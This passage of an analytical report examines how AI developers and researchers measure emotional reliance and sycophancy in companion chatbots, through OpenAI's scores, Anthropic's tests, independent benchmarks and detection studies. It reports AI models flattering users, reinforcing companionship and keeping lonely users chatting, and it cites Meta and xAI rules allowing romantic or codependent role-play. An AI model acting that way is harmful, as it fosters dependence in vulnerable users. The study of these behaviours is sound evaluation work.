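Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has covered harmful manipulation since September 2025, but only where a model could change people's beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe, large-scale harm. A message asking Maya to stay up is far below that threshold. Character.AI's main change was to bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters, starting in November 2025. This protects children if the age checks work, but it sets no standard for how a companion should treat an adult.

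Meta and xAI did not publish their best-known rules themselves. In August 2025 Reuters reported that internal Meta standards had allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. A month earlier, instructions had circulated online for xAI's companion Ani to play a jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship with the user. If the instructions were genuine, xAI was asking for behaviour that OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to avoid. They would also be useful evidence for the claimant in a product liability case, who would not have to argue about whether the behaviour was an accident of training.

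### How OpenAI tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI first published scores for emotional reliance in October 2025, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The company gives a model difficult conversations based on real use, and another language model grades each reply on whether it breaks OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. Clinicians helped define what counts as unhealthy, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*.

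The score, which OpenAI called "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that do not break the policy. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 and the October version 0.976, so the grader marked about half of the first model's replies and 2.4% of the second's as violations. The test cases were hard, and OpenAI warns that these rates do not represent ordinary use.

The double negative in the name is accurate, because a reply can pass without being good. If Maya writes that the assistant is the only one she can talk to, a curt refusal to discuss it would probably pass. A friendly question about her day might also pass, though a reply that was reasonable on the first night would be a poor one by the hundredth.

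The jump from 0.507 to 0.976 means 95% fewer failures, but part of it may come from OpenAI's choice of test cases, which its existing models were not yet handling well. A model will usually look worse on a test made from its own failures. Suppose two models each give a bad reply in 5% of conversations, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made only of conversations that the first model got wrong, the first would score 0% and the second about 95%, although neither is better. Real models tend to make similar mistakes, which would shrink this effect, and OpenAI had trained the new version specifically to do better.

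Human reviewers found a smaller improvement than the automated test did. Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 replies on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance (The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*). On emotional reliance, the new model gave 42% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o (Neowin's *OpenAI says GPT-5 can recognize and respond to mental health crises*). The automated test compared two versions of GPT-5, so the two figures have different baselines, but 42% probably better indicates how much difference a clinician would notice.

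### The scores since October 2025

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI made emotional reliance part of its safety review before release. In December 2025 it announced that GPT-5.2 had scored higher again, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. By August 2026 it had added two more tests. In one, a simulated user tries to draw the model into bad replies over a long conversation that changes with each answer, and OpenAI reports the share of all the model's messages that follow its policy. The other applies stricter standards for under-18s to difficult cases. The table combines the October 2025 scores with those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026):

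| Model | Original test | Simulated users | Under-18 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 0.507 | – | – |
| GPT-5, October 2025 | 0.976 | – | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | 0.987 | – |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | 0.965 | 0.927 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | – | 0.988 | 0.944 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | – | 0.989 | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | – | 0.961 | 0.921 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | – | 0.965 | 0.927 |

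The scores in different columns aren't comparable, so they don't show that ChatGPT got slightly worse between October 2025 and August 2026. The conversations differ, as does the unit that OpenAI scores. OpenAI also changes its policies and graders over time, and it warns against comparing scores from different cards. In the August 2026 card, the main table for adults no longer has a line for emotional reliance, so the original series can't be continued from that card.

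Comparisons within a column are safer. GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant for paying users, and in tests with simulated users, the share of messages that broke the policy rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. OpenAI describes the two models as largely comparable on these tests, apart from a statistically significant decline on self-harm. It also says it saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users. That is reassuring, because real users are seldom as determined as the simulated ones, but OpenAI gives no figures.

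Small differences in the violation rate per reply can add up over a conversation. If each reply had an independent 1.1% chance of breaking the policy, about 20% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one violation. At 3.9%, about 55% would. Violations probably cluster in particular conversations, so both percentages would be lower, but each affected conversation would contain more violations. A developer could report the actual share of conversations with any violation alongside the share of replies.

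In September 2026 OpenAI began calling the score "safe" and reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, both with simulated users and in the under-18 test. With simulated users, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did not differ significantly from their predecessors.

OpenAI ran most of these tests without the extra safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. It also tested the August models at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use them that way. Both choices make sense for judging the model itself, but they make the results less informative about the product Maya uses, which may add helpful break reminders or unhelpful stored memories.

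Later in September the company released a public benchmark, described in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). It was developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as crises. It is meant to measure whether replies are helpful as well as safe, which addresses the main weakness of "not_unsafe". Two October system cards include it alongside the simulated-user test: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and, for GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

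### Anthropic's tests

In a post on user wellbeing, Anthropic reports tests for sycophancy and for suicide and self-harm. Neither measures reliance directly, although sycophancy comes close because undeserved praise may help keep people coming back. The results are for models from 2025, so they are more useful for understanding the tests than for judging Claude today.

| Share of appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
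|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with a clear risk of self-harm | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversation about self-harm | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a real mental health conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |
| Taking over a real conversation, tested for sycophancy | – | 16.5% | 10% |

The three models score almost the same on single messages but are 30 points apart over longer conversations. A developer that tested only single messages would have missed most of this difference, and reliance takes far longer to develop than any one conversation.

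To test for sycophancy, Anthropic has one Claude model act out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges and another grade the result, and people check a sample of the grades. Lower scores are better, and the 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1. In November 2025, they also beat the other leading models on Petri, a public version of the same tool that anyone can run on any model to check the comparison. But a grader from the same family as the model it grades may share some of its blind spots and miss a kind of flattery that both produce.

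The scores in the last row of the table look much worse. For this test, Anthropic took real conversations with older models and had the new ones continue them. A model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time, which Anthropic attributes to training that encouraged it to push back, sometimes more than users would like. The scores are hard to interpret because Anthropic did not select conversations that had already gone wrong. But the test is closer to Maya's situation than a fresh chat is. If her company switched to a less flattering model, that model would start with four months of stored memories and a user who expected praise.

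### Independent benchmarks

Researchers outside the companies have built tests that address companionship more directly. In *INTIMA* (2025), Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite wrote 368 messages like those people send to AI companions, covering 31 behaviours such as confiding in one or giving it a name. They sorted the replies of four models into those that reinforce companionship, those that maintain boundaries and those that do neither. All four reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

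That finding describes how the models respond more than any danger to users. A warm reply to a lonely person reinforces companionship, but it may still be the right reply. To judge this, a tester would need to know what else the person has in their life, which is rarely clear from a single message.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Sturgeon and colleagues, is broader and tests six ways an assistant can support people's control over their own lives, including encouraging them to learn, leaving important decisions to them and maintaining social boundaries. The models gave low to moderate support. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding attempts to manipulate people's values. A good overall score can therefore hide a weakness in the area that matters most to the autonomy view.

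The largest independent test, reported by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, used more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model variants and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide. Transluce also had special access to study how the consumer apps differ from the programming interfaces that most outside testers use. The difference matters for reliance too, because a test through a programming interface would not include a goodnight message that the app sends.

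*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes further research in which chatbots recognised distress well but often failed to refer people to help. A similar gap could exist for reliance. A model might detect that Maya is up late again but keep chatting.

### Detecting overreliance in real conversations

A company could look for signs of overreliance in what users write instead of testing how models reply. Nguyen and colleagues tried this in their November 2026 study of donated conversations with Replika and Character.AI. Three to five people labelled each conversation for 14 behaviours, and the researchers then asked three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, to find the same behaviours.

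The two behaviours that no model detected were returning compulsively to the chatbot and saying that one no longer needs to talk to anyone else. These are among the closest to what most people mean by harmful reliance. They were also the rarest, with one example of the first and five of the second. Models can detect confiding and trust in a transcript, but the study had too few examples to show whether they can detect compulsion.

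Even the successful detectors would raise many false alarms in practice. Nguyen and colleagues tested them on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour. In the full collection, only 178 of 12,726 messages (1.4%) showed users seeking comfort from the AI in a way that counted as emotional dependence. The best detector for this behaviour scored 0.784 on a measure that combines the share of real cases it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. If both shares were 78.4% in the test, then among 10,000 messages with the 1.4% rate, the detector would find about 110 of the 140 real cases and wrongly flag about 530 other messages, so roughly five in six alarms would be false. The true proportion might be lower, because the researchers deliberately included difficult negative examples, which are less common in ordinary chats.

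The researchers recommend responding only to recurring patterns, which would reduce the harm from these errors unless the detector kept making the same mistake about the same person. The detectors also used up to five messages on either side of the one they were classifying. A live system would have to decide without the later messages or wait for them.

### Months of use

None of these tests follows a person for as long as Maya has been using her assistant. OpenAI's simulated conversations are long, but each is a single conversation. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable dates, the donated chat histories lasted 92 days on average, but half lasted about two and a half hours or less.

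Larger samples alone would not solve this problem. Every reply Maya receives could pass these tests even if her total use of the AI crowds out her friends. Tests with simulated users can't detect this, because simulated users have no friendships or jobs to neglect.

Developers might learn a little more by simulating a user who returns for a hundred evenings, with memory switched on, and checking whether the model eventually mentions the pattern. This would test the model's conduct over time, but it still wouldn't show how that conduct affects a person.

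### Whether clinicians agree

A grader can apply a policy very consistently even if the policy is wrong. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate replies in October 2025, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. How good that is depends on how often they approved replies. If two clinicians each approved 80% of replies at random, they would agree 68% of the time, so 74% agreement would be only slightly better than chance. If each approved half at random, they would agree 50% of the time, and 74% would look respectable.

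The automated scores still have some use despite this disagreement. If the same grader marks two models, a large difference between their scores is probably meaningful. But clinicians disagree about a quarter of the replies, or close to it, so it makes little sense to treat a change from 0.989 to 0.961 as a precise measure of clinical safety.

The people who labelled the conversations for Nguyen and colleagues came from computer science and communication. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was fairly good, with a median of 0.76 where 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest, at 0.53, for compulsive return, the behaviour closest to addiction. The study did not test whether clinicians reading the same conversations would reach the same judgements.

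### Outcome data

System cards report what models write, not whether users end up better or worse off.

The 28-day ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab is the closest any developer has come to publishing outcome data. It was a single study of an older model, and the system cards described here do not repeat its measures of loneliness and dependence for newer models. The rates of attachment and dependency that OpenAI and Anthropic have published measure only how often warning signs appear in text. These rates could fall because users were doing better, because they had learned not to mention their feelings to the chatbot, or because the most dependent users had moved to another product.

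Companies may know more than they publish. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven firms, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. OpenAI could add questions about users' lives to the live tests it already runs before a full release. If it asked people who wanted to cut down their use whether they had managed to, it might find that a model scoring 0.96 on its reliance test helped more of them than one scoring 0.99.
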